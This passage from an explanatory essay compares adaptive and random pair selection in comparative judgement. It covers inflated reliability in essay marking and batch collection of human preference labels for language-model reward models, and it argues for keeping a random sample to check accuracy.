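Adaptive pairing may still order the essays better than the same number of random comparisons, even if the statistic is inflated. In a simulation, the researcher can check this against the true scores, as Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos did for their adaptive schemes. An exam board has no true scores. If it uses the inflated statistic to decide when to stop collecting judgements, it will stop too early and overestimate how many labels adaptive pairing saves.

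### How providers responded

According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, Digital Assess made its scheme less adaptive because of these concerns. No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped investigating an adaptive scheme of its own.

RM Compare, another provider, still promotes adaptive pairing. Its own *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* calls Bramley's criticism vital and claims that the results are now efficient and reliable. Its *Adaptivity* refers users to a 2018 paper by Rangel-Smith and Lynch and a 2021 paper by Richard Kimbell on the problem. *Adaptivity* also describes a session that reached a reliability of 0.86 after 12 rounds, and says administrators can stop a session once it reaches the level they want. Whether it is safe to stop then depends on how well the provider has removed the inflation from the reliability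 figure.

One remedy is a longer random opening. In the coin-toss example, extending the opening from 10 to 40 comparisons per essay, followed by 10 adaptive ones, reduces the false reliability from about 0.75 to about 0.2. But four-fifths of the comparisons are then random, so adaptive pairing can do little to reduce the total number needed.

Collecting a separate random sample costs less. In the same example with the short opening, the fitted scores predict that essays in the top half will beat those in the bottom half 73% of the time, but on fresh random pairs they would win about 50% of the time. A hundred comparisons between the halves are enough to show the difference, because the margin of error is about ten percentage points. The organiser has to keep these comparisons out of the fit until after the check.

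### Batches from updated models

Language-model developers have often adapted the outputs being compared instead of the choice of pairs. In its 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic describes updating its models roughly weekly with fresh human labels. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 also describes collecting labels in weekly batches, with newer versions of the model supplying outputs as the project went on. In both cases, earlier labels affect later pairs by changing the model that writes the outputs. Neither paper describes a rule for scoring candidate pairs and sending the most informative to annotators.

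This is adaptive in a weaker sense than the rules tested in most experiments. It can still bring much of the benefit of online collection, and it is easier to organise because annotators can work through a batch in any order. Anthropic's dataset also came from a small workforce, which Chiang and colleagues list as 143 annotators for 338,704 conversations, compared with about 90,000 users for a similar number on Chatbot Arena. It is easier to give new instructions between batches to a team of that size than to anonymous visitors.

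More recent reports, including *HelpSteer3-Preference*, *Olmo 3* and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, explain how developers form pairs but don't describe using people's earlier answers to choose later pairs. These accounts help other developers reproduce the datasets, but they can't show how many human labels adaptive pairing would have saved.

Collecting labels in batches also makes it easy to check the reward model. If a developer draws pairs at random from the current policy's outputs, they can test the existing reward model on each new batch before training on that batch. If the model predicts 70% of the labels correctly in one batch and 62% in the next, either the new outputs are harder to tell apart or the policy now produces outputs too different from those the reward model learned from. Repeat labels on some of the pairs would help to distinguish these explanations. If the developer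 had instead filled the second batch with pairs on which the reward model was uncertain, they would expect low accuracy and learn little from it.

### The value of a random sample

Labels collected for one estimate can be poorly suited to another. Concentrating votes on the leading chatbots helps to decide which ranks first but provides less information about cheaper models that a business might use. Comparing essays with similar current scores gives little direct evidence of how far apart good and bad essays are. A later reward model may also use features that the original selection rule ignored, and the pairs that were most informative for the old model may not be informative for the new one.

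Reweighting can correct some of this if the collector records the probability of drawing each pair. Every pair also needs some chance of selection, a condition that Chiang and colleagues build into their method. If a rule always takes the highest-scoring pairs, no weights can make up for the missing ones. Even a small chance of selection may not help much, because a pair drawn at a hundredth of the uniform rate needs a weight of 100 on each label, and a single careless answer can then distort the result.

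Setting aside some randomly drawn pairs avoids the need for large weights. With 500 such labels, a collector can measure a reward model's accuracy to within about four percentage points. If adaptive pairing needs 6,700 labels instead of 10,000 random ones, the extra 500 bring the total to 7,200, still a saving of 28%. If adaptive pairing saves only 5%, as in the Chatbot Arena simulation for scores, the random sample uses up the whole saving, and the collector might as well draw every pair at random.
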